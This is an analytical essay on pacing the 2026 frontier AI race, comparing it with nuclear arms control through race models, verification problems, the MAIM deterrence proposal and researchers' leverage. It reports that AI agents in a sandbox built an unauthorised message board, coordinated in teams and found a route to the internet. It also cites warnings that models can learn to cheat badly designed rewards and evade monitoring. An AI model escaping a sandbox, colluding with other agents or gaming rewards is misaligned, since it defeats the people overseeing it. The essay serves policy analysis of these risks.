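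On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They did not propose a number for the limits, which would rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, starting with whether it could still monitor what its models were doing. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they asked other developers to make the same commitment.

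Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. He published Anthropic's own figures and argued that perplexity would make a bad limit by itself. Companies improve a pretrained model with reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets rewards for success, and this can add a great deal of ability without changing the pretraining figure at all. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report, gives his comparison of OpenAI's models on an index of general capability:

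| Model | Log-perplexity after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the number, and that a limit on pretraining would lead them to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model can learn to cheat if the rewards are badly designed. He would combine several measures, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, embedded auditors, and a wait before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

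The comparison weakens the case for perplexity as the only measure, but OpenAI had proposed using it alongside other evaluations. Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies split text into tokens differently and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Other simple measures have also become less useful. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, so Biden's 2023 reporting rule would not have covered them.

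American and Soviet seismologists had a similar dispute in 1959 over how to measure an underground explosion. In this case, though, both companies disclosed information they would normally keep from a rival. The July signatories had asked for technical tools, and these figures are the first contribution to those tools that people outside the companies can use.

### New models, more money

The companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. It has since put some newer releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18 and has not announced a similar delay. One of its managers said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

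Spending is also rising quickly. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend as much as $740 billion in total in 2026. Tom's Hardware puts their 2025 total at about $410 billion. Some of this money has nothing to do with AI, but much of it pays for data centres that will train and run models for years. A company that has paid for data centres has a strong reason to use them, even if its chief executive has signed a warning about AI.

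Judged by delay, the warnings of 2026 have probably achieved a little. OpenAI and Anthropic each lost some weeks and say they did so for safety. It is harder to show that the letters and the resignation caused these delays, since the Hugging Face incident and the failed tests gave both companies other reasons to slow down. The warnings did more to bring about embedded evaluation, because Amodei proposed it in one of them and publicly adopted it, and his main rival followed within about two months.

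| Request | Response | Effect by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training for six months (March 2023) | No leading laboratory paused | No visible delay |
| Treat extinction from AI as a global priority (May 2023) | Heads of three leading companies signed | More attention, no limit |
| Ban superintelligence for now (October 2025) | Sanders and Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 | No law |
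| Develop tools for pacing (July 2026) | OpenAI and Anthropic published pretraining figures | Some shared data, no agreed measure |
| Admit embedded evaluators (September 2026) | Anthropic and OpenAI did; the White House accord promised outside auditors | Outsiders know more, but companies can redact |
| Slow down together (September 2026) | Altman agreed; OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work | Separate delays of weeks, no joint limit |
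| Coordinate with China (September 2026) | Incident channel, dialogue, and a promise to keep humans in military decisions | No limit on development and no announced way to check the promise |
| Require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next (November 2026) | Anthropic waits 14 days voluntarily | No law |

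## Is the competition in AI the same kind of race?

The nuclear arms race happened only once. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the attempt to control the bomb in the 1940s is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. The attempt's failure is therefore weak evidence that international control would fail for another technology. They suggest studying the many smaller episodes within those years instead, such as officials taking in new information, forming beliefs and settling on a strategy.

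Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, is more confident about the comparison. She searched journal databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language works that combined terms such as "arms control" with "artificial intelligence", then checked their reference lists for more. She kept 43 works that used a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations about AI. They cover the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

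Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ greatly. Concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence and stability, help people describe exactly how AI is different. Failures such as the Baruch Plan show what to avoid. Governments also once discussed handing a whole industry to an international body, which makes equally bold ideas for AI easier to take seriously.

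The argument about failures requires the nuclear and AI races to be more alike than Hatz allows. The Baruch Plan is a warning for AI only if the reasons it failed, such as Stalin's fear of inspectors, have counterparts today. Her method also favoured the analogy, because she excluded works that discussed it without going into nuclear history or without recommending anything.

### Where the two races differ

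According to Hatz, scholars tend to agree that the competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology used throughout the economy, not a weapon, though they accept that military uses of AI could produce one. Klyman and Piliero (2024) write in *AI and the A-bomb* that a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so outsiders can tell a peaceful programme from a military one. They find no such distinction in AI because the technology is so general. A system that helps scientists make new drugs, for example, could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

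The line between civilian and military nuclear work looks clearer now than it did to the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants, who doubted that inspectors could police it. It is still not entirely clear, because several countries extract plutonium for civilian power. Governments made the line workable through decades of rules and inspections, and they might do something similar in AI, for example by drawing a line at using a model to build its successor.

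The difference in economic value is harder to dismiss. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that in the 1940s nobody knew what atomic energy would be worth, and it existed in only a few places. The international authority proposed in 1946 would have taken over an industry that barely existed. Companies around the world already use AI, so a limit on it would cost them money immediately.

Private companies also lead the work on AI, whereas governments paid for and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades. Klyman and Piliero counted 51 notable machine-learning models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable thought the companies' lead limited the US government's ability to direct the research.

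Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks, compares the head of a frontier AI company with an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. In both cases one person makes decisions that could harm millions, although the harm from an AI model comes later, when people misuse it. But voters elect the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order. AI executives have no democratic mandate and answer to investors. She concludes that corporate goodwill is not enough and that rules have to cover every company.

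Private ownership makes some kinds of control easier, though. A government can regulate companies on its own territory without a treaty, as Congress did with atomic energy in 1946. But it can also punish a company for holding back. Gibbons recounts that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to give in on autonomous weapons and surveillance, a designation that courts found unlawful.

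Gibbons finds a larger difference in surety, the American military's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. Armies guard warheads, but AI companies make money by spreading their models as widely as possible. Unlike warheads, the models can also act by themselves. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents in a sandbox, a sealed computer environment. The agents set up an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided into teams and found a weakness that let them reach the internet.

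Nuclear history includes one fear of an uncontrolled disaster. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the work went on. They could settle the question with known physics, but nobody can yet calculate how an AI system more capable than its makers would behave.

The danger of losing control could make restraint easier, because a runaway AI system would also harm the country that built it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies share the risk of a disaster. They do not race if the risk is high enough, but they can go on racing forever if it is low. In practice, restraint depends on how much risk governments believe there is. Trump has described the technology's risks to humans as "a hoax", according to MyJoyOnline's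 *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet*.

Those risks are also harder to see than the bomb's. Everyone could see what had happened to Hiroshima, while the worst dangers of AI are still predictions. Zaidi and Dafoe think these dangers may seem fantastic to people who have not studied the theory behind them. Klyman and Piliero hope that governments will act without a catastrophe like the one that preceded nuclear controls.

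But the destruction of Hiroshima put international control on the agenda without getting anyone to accept it. Agreements came after scares over fallout and over slow messages during the Cuban missile crisis, each of which pointed to a specific remedy. A visible AI disaster could therefore help, but mainly if people already had a remedy that fitted it.

The most important difference for a future agreement is probably that the value of nuclear weapons levels off. Once a country has a second-strike capability, more warheads add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point where this would happen with AI. Trump evidently does not expect one either. At the signing of the White House accord in September, he said there was "probably not going to" be a second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

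The size of the winner's advantage can determine whether racing makes sense. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a country a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the winner's advantage. It sets safety at 1 for a country that joins a moratorium and 0.85 for one that races. Suppose those numbers are the chances of avoiding a disaster, which has a payoff of 0. A country certain to lose under a moratorium would get 1 − W, and it could get at most 0.85 by racing. Racing therefore cannot leave it better off if W is less than 0.15, but if W is close to 1, even a modest improvement in the chance of winning may be worth the risk.

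Nuclear history gives some reason to doubt that W is close to 1. Many officials in 1950 thought falling behind on the hydrogen bomb would be fatal, but within about a decade bigger bombs were becoming less useful. Something similar could happen in AI if rivals can copy most of an advance within months. But the superpowers kept building until both had enough weapons to feel safe, and nobody knows what "enough" would mean in AI.

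In some ways the situation with AI is more favourable. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the superpowers of the 1940s had incompatible economic systems and knew little about each other. The United States and China trade with each other, compete in many of the same markets, and can read each other's published research.

### What a lead can buy

Some people argue that the United States should stay ahead of China because a lead would give it time to make AI safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that shows when this could work.

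In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the safety levels the other teams chose.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

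If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team:

safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. The second team can win only if its safety level is more than 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the second team can overtake it by choosing just under 0.5, for an expected payoff of almost 0.5. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the second team overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.6, overtaking is worth just under 0.3 and letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the second team has no reason to overtake. The leader therefore chooses 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40 percent.

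The leader could be completely safe with a lead of 0.5, or with the original lead of 0.3 if enmity fell to 0.3. If enmity rose to 1, a lead of 0.3 would allow a safety level of only 0.3, and the risk of disaster would be 70 percent.

The risk also depends on how many teams compete and what they know. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the average risk of disaster when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2.

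| | No team knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity make disaster more likely, and, more surprisingly, so does information about the teams' capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut safety than a team that doesn't know where it stands. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) qualifies this result with a later model, in which public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge, except in races where a small lead makes victory much more likely. The race modeled by Armstrong and colleagues is an extreme case of this exception, because the team with the highest score always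 wins.

Secrecy is also bad for agreements. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that agree to pace themselves but can hide their newest capabilities until they release them. A longer delay before release lets a cheater build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting. So openness could make a pacing agreement easier to keep, even though it could make an unrestrained race more dangerous.

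America's lead over China can give American companies time for safety work only if they slow down together, which is the second step in Amodei's proposal. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are closer to each other than to their Chinese rivals. In the model, the time a leader can give up for safety is limited to its lead over the next team, whoever that is. If Anthropic slowed down by six months, an American competitor would probably pass it long before a Chinese one did.

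A lead also improves safety only once the leader uses it to slow down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing would probably take time and money away from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. It also suggests that officials who cannot accept falling behind might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

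Efforts to extend the lead can also increase enmity. Anthropic argued in a May 2026 report that advanced chips were still essential for training frontier models. According to an account from Fudan University, the company warned that Chinese laboratories could narrow the gap to a few months by using loopholes in export controls, renting computers abroad and distilling American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of better ones. Tighter controls might preserve the lead, but if they increased it from 0.3 to 0.45 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety in the model would stay at 0.6. Nobody can measure enmity this way, so the example shows only that the size of the lead is not enough to judge the policy.

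Secrecy may not protect the lead for long either. In Hatz's summary, Ord argues from the Manhattan Project that key ideas would leak even under security as strict as that at Los Alamos. Rivals would stay close behind, so a company that postponed its safety work until just before it built powerful AI would have little time to do it.

Armstrong and his colleagues assume that the teams choose once and that their capabilities are fixed. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, lets the weaker country catch up. If the countries are only moderately hostile, or the weaker one is far behind, the weaker one uses a risky technology only if it catches up. If they are very hostile and the weaker one is close behind, it cuts corners to try to win. In that case, catching up lowers the shared risk.

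A country just behind a bitter rival may therefore be more dangerous than one that has caught up. This complicates the case for chip controls, which may discourage China from gambling if they keep it far behind, but encourage it to gamble if they leave it angry and only a few months behind. Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can fail to reduce the danger, because countries become willing to use the technology sooner.

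Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind leads to risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simple game. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. People playing a game do not face the end of their company or country, so the result supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

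### Is China racing?

In 2017 China's government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution", as Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told reporters that month that China "very much sees it as a race".

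Other specialists think China is running a different race. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers wanted to put AI to use and were not aiming for artificial general intelligence. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials who want AI throughout the domestic economy, in forms they can monitor and steer. The China analyst Lizzi Lee said that "AI isn't the moon landing" and that China could gain a great deal of influence by making capable AI cheap and widely available, even if America built the best models.

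These accounts are compatible. A government can compete for customers, influence and economic growth without trying to be the first to build superintelligence. The distinction matters for pacing, because a country that mainly wants to spread existing AI through its economy would lose less from a limit on the most advanced models than one trying to build superintelligence first.

A shortage of computing power partly forces this choice on China. The United States bans the export of the most advanced AI chips to China, though China has cheaper electricity for its data centres. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that constraints on the industry, as well as government priorities, have led Chinese developers to compete in other ways. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), based on a visit to the industry's main conference in Shanghai, describes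 an industry that is "building around compute constraints". If the chip shortage explains China's present strategy, the strategy could change once the shortage eases.

Chinese models are nevertheless close to the best American ones. Stanford researchers found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek briefly matched the top American model in February 2025. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 percent. That figure is a difference in test scores, while Amodei's six to twelve months is a difference in time, and a small gap in scores can take months to close. Several Chinese companies also publish their models for anyone to download, so any American lead over China is partly a lead over models that the whole world can use.

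American companies have had reasons to exaggerate the race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how they used the fear of China to argue for military contracts, export controls and lighter regulation. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". At the time, Wang was the head of Scale AI, which sells data for training AI. The US Air Force had a similar interest in high estimates of Soviet missiles in the 1950s. An interested party can still be right, but its estimates need independent checking.

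Chinese officials recognise the danger of losing control of AI. In 2025 the country's internet regulator warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, replicate itself and compete "with humanity for control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the Chinese scientist Yi Zeng, who told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals contrary to human wishes and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that the article did not call for slowing down, and that some readers took it as the journal's own view and not a change in policy.

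Mint found that Chinese engineers and officials were unwilling to slow down while they were behind. Some engineers thought the threat was distant because their models trailed American ones by months or more. In July, Xi said that AI must stay under human control, then criticised countries that put their own security above that of others, which Mint read as a reference to American chip bans. This position is common for a country that is behind, and China also takes it on nuclear weapons.

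Some Chinese companies now want to automate AI research. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly take human-level AI seriously, but not superintelligence. Chan's description of government policy in April may therefore understate what the companies are trying to do by the end of the year.

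On this evidence, China is competing hard in AI, but there is little sign of a state programme to reach superintelligence first. Anyone who assumes there is one could be repeating the mistake of the Allies, who assumed that Germany had a full bomb programme when it did not. It would be just as careless to assume that China will never start a superintelligence programme. American policy could help lead it to start one, particularly when the president says there will be no second place.

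The race between American companies would also continue if China were not competing. Their closest rivals are each other, and they were competing for customers, staff and investors before the US government adopted the idea of a national race.

### What can outsiders check?

Every serious nuclear agreement depended on what countries could learn about each other. Zaidi and Dafoe think this was easier with nuclear weapons than it is with AI, because countries could detect tests and missiles from outside and control the supply of materials without disrupting much industry. Tests, missiles and materials each have a rough counterpart in AI.

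| | Nuclear weapons | AI | The difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Fissile material | Advanced chips | Chips give off no radiation and have many ordinary uses |
| Large plant | Enrichment plants and reactors | Data centres | Outsiders can see the building but not what its computers are doing |
| Sign of progress | Test explosion | Training run | Nothing shakes the ground or drifts across a border |
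| Finished product | Warhead on a missile | Trained model | A model is a file, and copies leave no gap in the original |

Chips are the most promising thing to control. Klyman and Piliero note that both a bomb and an advanced AI model need physical inputs that few countries can supply, and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. Hatz describes work by Mauricio Baker, who studied the successes and failures of nuclear verification and argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty might be no harder than problems arms inspectors have already solved, if negotiators concentrate on chips and start preparing the methods early.

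A limit on chips or computing would be less exact than a limit on fissile material. A bomb needs a certain minimum of uranium or plutonium, but better methods let companies build more capable models with the same chips. Biden's 2023 reporting rule would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A treaty would have to lower its threshold repeatedly, and each time it would cover a larger number of ordinary businesses.

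Inspectors could also learn too much. Inside a large data centre, they might come across military work, trade secrets and customers' data, whereas inspectors at a nuclear power station find out little about a country's aircraft or banks. The Reagan administration raised a similar problem in 1984, when it told Congress that it could not verify a full ban on anti-satellite weapons, because ordinary spacecraft could serve as weapons and inspecting them might reveal too much. An AI inspector would need to confirm how a company was using its chips without seeing everything that ran on them. Engineers might be able to build tools for this, but governments have not yet agreed to use any.

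Outsiders can currently check three things reasonably well. Satellites can photograph large data centres and their power supplies, which gives a rough idea of how much computing power the centres could hold. Anyone with access can test a model after its release, and researchers can examine a downloadable one in detail. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can look at internal practices, although both companies can redact what they publish.

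Governments cannot reliably tell what a foreign company has built but not released, whether a data centre is training a new model or serving customers, or how many copies of a model exist. If Anthropic postponed a training run, Chinese inspectors could not confirm it, and American inspectors would have the same problem with a delay in China. Unlike a country testing a hydrogen bomb, a company can train a powerful model and use it internally for months without producing any signal detectable from abroad.

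Klyman and Piliero would therefore focus more on limiting what countries do with AI than on limiting what they build. They point to the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which set rules for how navies behave near each other but did not limit their ships. An AI version could require countries to give notice of dangerous incidents or of the start of a large training run. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September resembles the requirement to report incidents. Rules on conduct are easier to check than limits on what countries build, because others can see many violations. But they may see them only after the damage is done, which is too late if the danger is losing control of a system during its development.

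### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of inspectors. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, as a counterpart to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, if one country tried to dominate the others with superintelligence, its rivals could sabotage the data centres it needed, and this threat would deter it from trying. Hatz treats the proposal as a good example of how a nuclear idea can help people think about AI under different conditions.

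One attraction of the proposal is that a country that is behind could stop the leader instead of cutting corners on safety to overtake it. The threat of being stopped might also help enforce a pacing agreement.

Nuclear deterrence was fairly stable because second-strike forces could survive an attack. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project, by contrast works only while data centres remain easy to attack. A country that feared sabotage would hide its data centres, spread them out or put them underground, which would weaken the threat. Each side would also have to know when the other was getting close to superintelligence, which outsiders cannot now check. A mistake like the missile gap could then lead to an attack on a project that was not close to superintelligence.

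Under MAIM, countries threaten a rival that is still developing a technology, rather than one that uses its weapons, as in nuclear deterrence. That makes MAIM closer to George Eliot's 1949 proposal to bomb Soviet atomic plants if Moscow refused the Baruch Plan. A cyberattack would be less violent than bombing, but China, Russia and the United States all have nuclear weapons, and none of them could be sure how another would respond to an attack on its most valuable computers. Hatz's review also includes a suggestion by Seth Baum and colleagues that rival powers use deterrence to protect essential AI infrastructure instead, by threatening retaliation against anyone who attacked it, so that each could keep its data centres in relative peace.

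## Do AI researchers have more power over their race than atomic scientists had?

Some of the AI researchers giving warnings run the leading projects, so they can slow part of the race themselves, a power that atomic scientists lacked. But AI researchers have not had much more success persuading governments than Szilard or Oppenheimer did. Companies also need their staff less as AI takes over more of the work, which weakens the researchers' leverage.

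### Warning before the danger is visible

Most atomic scientists organised only after Hiroshima, when the United States already had the bomb and the plants to make more. The few who warned earlier, such as Bohr and Franck's committee, had to do so in secret. AI researchers are warning publicly while companies are still developing the systems they fear. They can also appeal to voters. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the midterm elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

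Warning early also makes the danger easier to deny. After August 1945 nobody could deny that the atomic bomb was real. Trump can still say of AI that "the robots are not going to be taking over the world", as Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The Hugging Face incident gave researchers a real example, but it did little damage.

An early warning can speed up a race, because telling a president that AI may soon escape human control also tells him how powerful it will be. Roosevelt responded to Einstein's warning by starting a programme, and Trump responded to the warnings of September 2026 with "Whoever wins AI, wins." Even so, AI researchers have the advantage of timing, because companies and governments have not yet made many of the important decisions.

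### Who can change the plan

Atomic scientists worked on a project that the government had ordered and owned. Even Oppenheimer's advisory committee could only make recommendations, and Truman overruled it in a seven-minute meeting. The head of an AI company may share Szilard's fears but also has some of the authority that General Groves had, and can postpone a training run without asking the government, as Amodei did in November.

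Most people who signed the July statement are employees, whose position is closer to that of the Chicago physicists. They can still put pressure on their employers. Scientific American's *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI* describes how Google's staff objected in 2018 to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to develop AI for drone surveillance and targeting, and eventually got the company to drop it. No group of scientists stopped any part of the Manhattan Project. But the Google staff's success was limited to one contract at one company, and Fujimoto and Benz list later partnerships between AI developers and military contractors, including OpenAI with Anduril and Meta with Lockheed Martin.

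In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto likens the dispute between AI companies and governments to the one between Oppenheimer and Truman, and expects the governments to win. The comparison overstates Trump's power in one respect. Truman could order a hydrogen bomb because the government owned the laboratories, but Trump has not ordered Anthropic to train a model faster.

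The president has other powers over the companies. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how the administration used export controls that June to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and asked OpenAI to restrict the release of another model family. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. The administration was pressing the companies to hold back, but a government that wanted more speed could use its contracts and regulations to push them to move faster, or take over the industry, as Congress did with atomic energy in 1946.

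At present, competition limits the companies more than the government does. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote when he signed the July statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. The delays that OpenAI and Anthropic have since announced show that a company will accept a delay of some weeks on its own, but neither has offered to give up its place in the race.

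### Would the work stop without them?

Scientists can also refuse to take part. Lise Meitner, who had helped explain fission, turned down an invitation to join the Manhattan Project, and Joseph Rotblat left the project. Neither decision appears to have delayed the bomb. The project had well over 100,000 workers at its peak, and other physicists could do the work Meitner and Rotblat would have done.

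A few atomic scientists were much harder to replace than the rest. The hydrogen bomb project had no workable design until Teller and Ulam found one early in 1951, and finding one might have taken longer without them. But a boycott by experts works only if everyone who could do the essential work joins it, and Teller, who had wanted the weapon since the war, probably would not have joined.

Researchers have some influence because AI companies compete hard for them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out that someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is proud of. Recruits may also improve a company's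 practices without slowing it down. A talented researcher who chooses Anthropic over OpenAI for its safety work still strengthens one of the race's leaders.

The companies' need for researchers may not last. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that within four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. How much this reduces researchers' power depends on what work the remaining staff do.

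Suppose a company has 1,000 equally productive researchers and 100 of them quit. If people do all the work, the company loses 10 percent of its output until it replaces them. If AI does 80 percent of the work and can carry on without them, the company loses only 2 percent. But if a researcher still has to choose and check every experiment the AI runs, the AI's output falls too, and the loss stays close to 10 percent.

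The July signatories fear the point at which AI no longer needs human researchers to direct its development. A walkout would slow the work least at that point, which is when they would most want to slow it. Atomic scientists never faced this problem, because no bomb could design its successor. Whenever a walkout happens, the most worried researchers also tend to leave first, which leaves decisions to their less worried colleagues.

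### Shares and motives

The atomic scientists had no ownership stake in the bomb project. Some had careers and laboratories to protect, but their opponents questioned their loyalty more often than their finances. Warnings from AI companies are much easier to dismiss as self-interest. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic's founders and employees held shares worth a combined $433 billion at the end of the company's first day on the stock market.

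The day after Amodei's September essay, David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor who chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Amodei and Altman in a post to "go ahead" and slow down. He argued that their two companies had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes the post at length. Sacks accused them of making regulation a condition of behaving responsibly. He suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself and keep out newer rivals. He added that safer models were good business anyway, because customers dislike unpredictable ones and a company could face huge damages claims if its AI enabled a serious cyberattack.

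Sacks was right that the companies could do something alone, and both did so within three months. But he mocked the idea that competition law stood in their way, and in the same post told them the easiest course was to "agree not to build" superintelligence. Competition law is meant to stop two dominant rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so they might need the exemption he objected to. By Amodei's figures, other American companies are only months behind, so a pact between the two would not hold back the most advanced AI for long.

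Amodei answers the charge of self-interest by saying that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does this, but not always. Trump unintentionally offered a different defence by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If strict rules would ruin Anthropic, as Trump suggested, it is hard to accept Sacks's view that they are a scheme to entrench it.

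A proposal can serve its author's interests and still be a good one. In 1958 Hans Bethe's panel argued for a test ban partly because it would preserve the American lead, and the Soviet Union had its own reasons to want one. It is more useful to ask what a company would give up under its own proposal than whether it would benefit. Anthropic gives up almost nothing at present by waiting 14 days before using a new model for research, but it loses time against its rivals if it postpones a training run. A binding speed limit would require every company to give something up, but it might also protect whoever was ahead when it began.

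Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, objects to self-regulation even by sincere people. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they hinder it.

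Karpf is particularly sceptical of embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. An evaluator who has the same skills as the company's staff but earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job at the company. If donors with a stake in Anthropic raise the evaluators' pay to match the staff's, the evaluators are not independent either. Karpf likens the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

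Evidence since then answers part of this. METR, the first group of evaluators at Anthropic, reported that the company was speeding up, an unflattering finding because Anthropic had called for slowing down. But Anthropic redacted some of the analysis and could presumably end the arrangement. Amodei has also asked for a law that would make evaluators compulsory, so it is unfair to say that he wants only self-regulation. Karpf would reply that Anthropic should not design the law.

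Government control alone would not guarantee a regulator's independence, because a regulator whose job includes winning the race will find it hard to slow it down. The Atomic Energy Commission was a public body under civilian leadership, yet it built nearly all of the American stockpile.

### Disagreement among the experts

Oppenheimer and his colleagues lost the argument against the hydrogen bomb in 1950 partly because officials who wanted it could cite Teller and Lawrence. People who oppose an AI slowdown can now cite Jensen Huang of Nvidia in a similar way. He has called the risks of AI overblown, and on September 14 he put Trump on the telephone in front of a conference audience so that the president could call the risks a hoax. When Huang resigned in November, Trump lobbied Nvidia's board, which reinstated Huang 11 days later.

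Huang's opinion carries less weight than Teller's did. Teller knew the physics as well as anyone on the other side, while Huang designs and sells chips and would lose sales if his customers slowed down. Most heads of the companies that build frontier models have at least expressed support for more caution. Even Alexandr Wang, whose advertisement had told Trump to win the "AI War", wrote as Meta's chief AI officer that alignment could become "the gating factor for scaling", according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. Meta would then build larger models only as fast as it could make them behave as people intend.

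The July statement won broad support partly because its demands were modest. Mowshowitz praises its wording in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* because people could sign without agreeing that anyone should slow down yet, or even on how great the danger was. The signatories' comments differed widely, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response.

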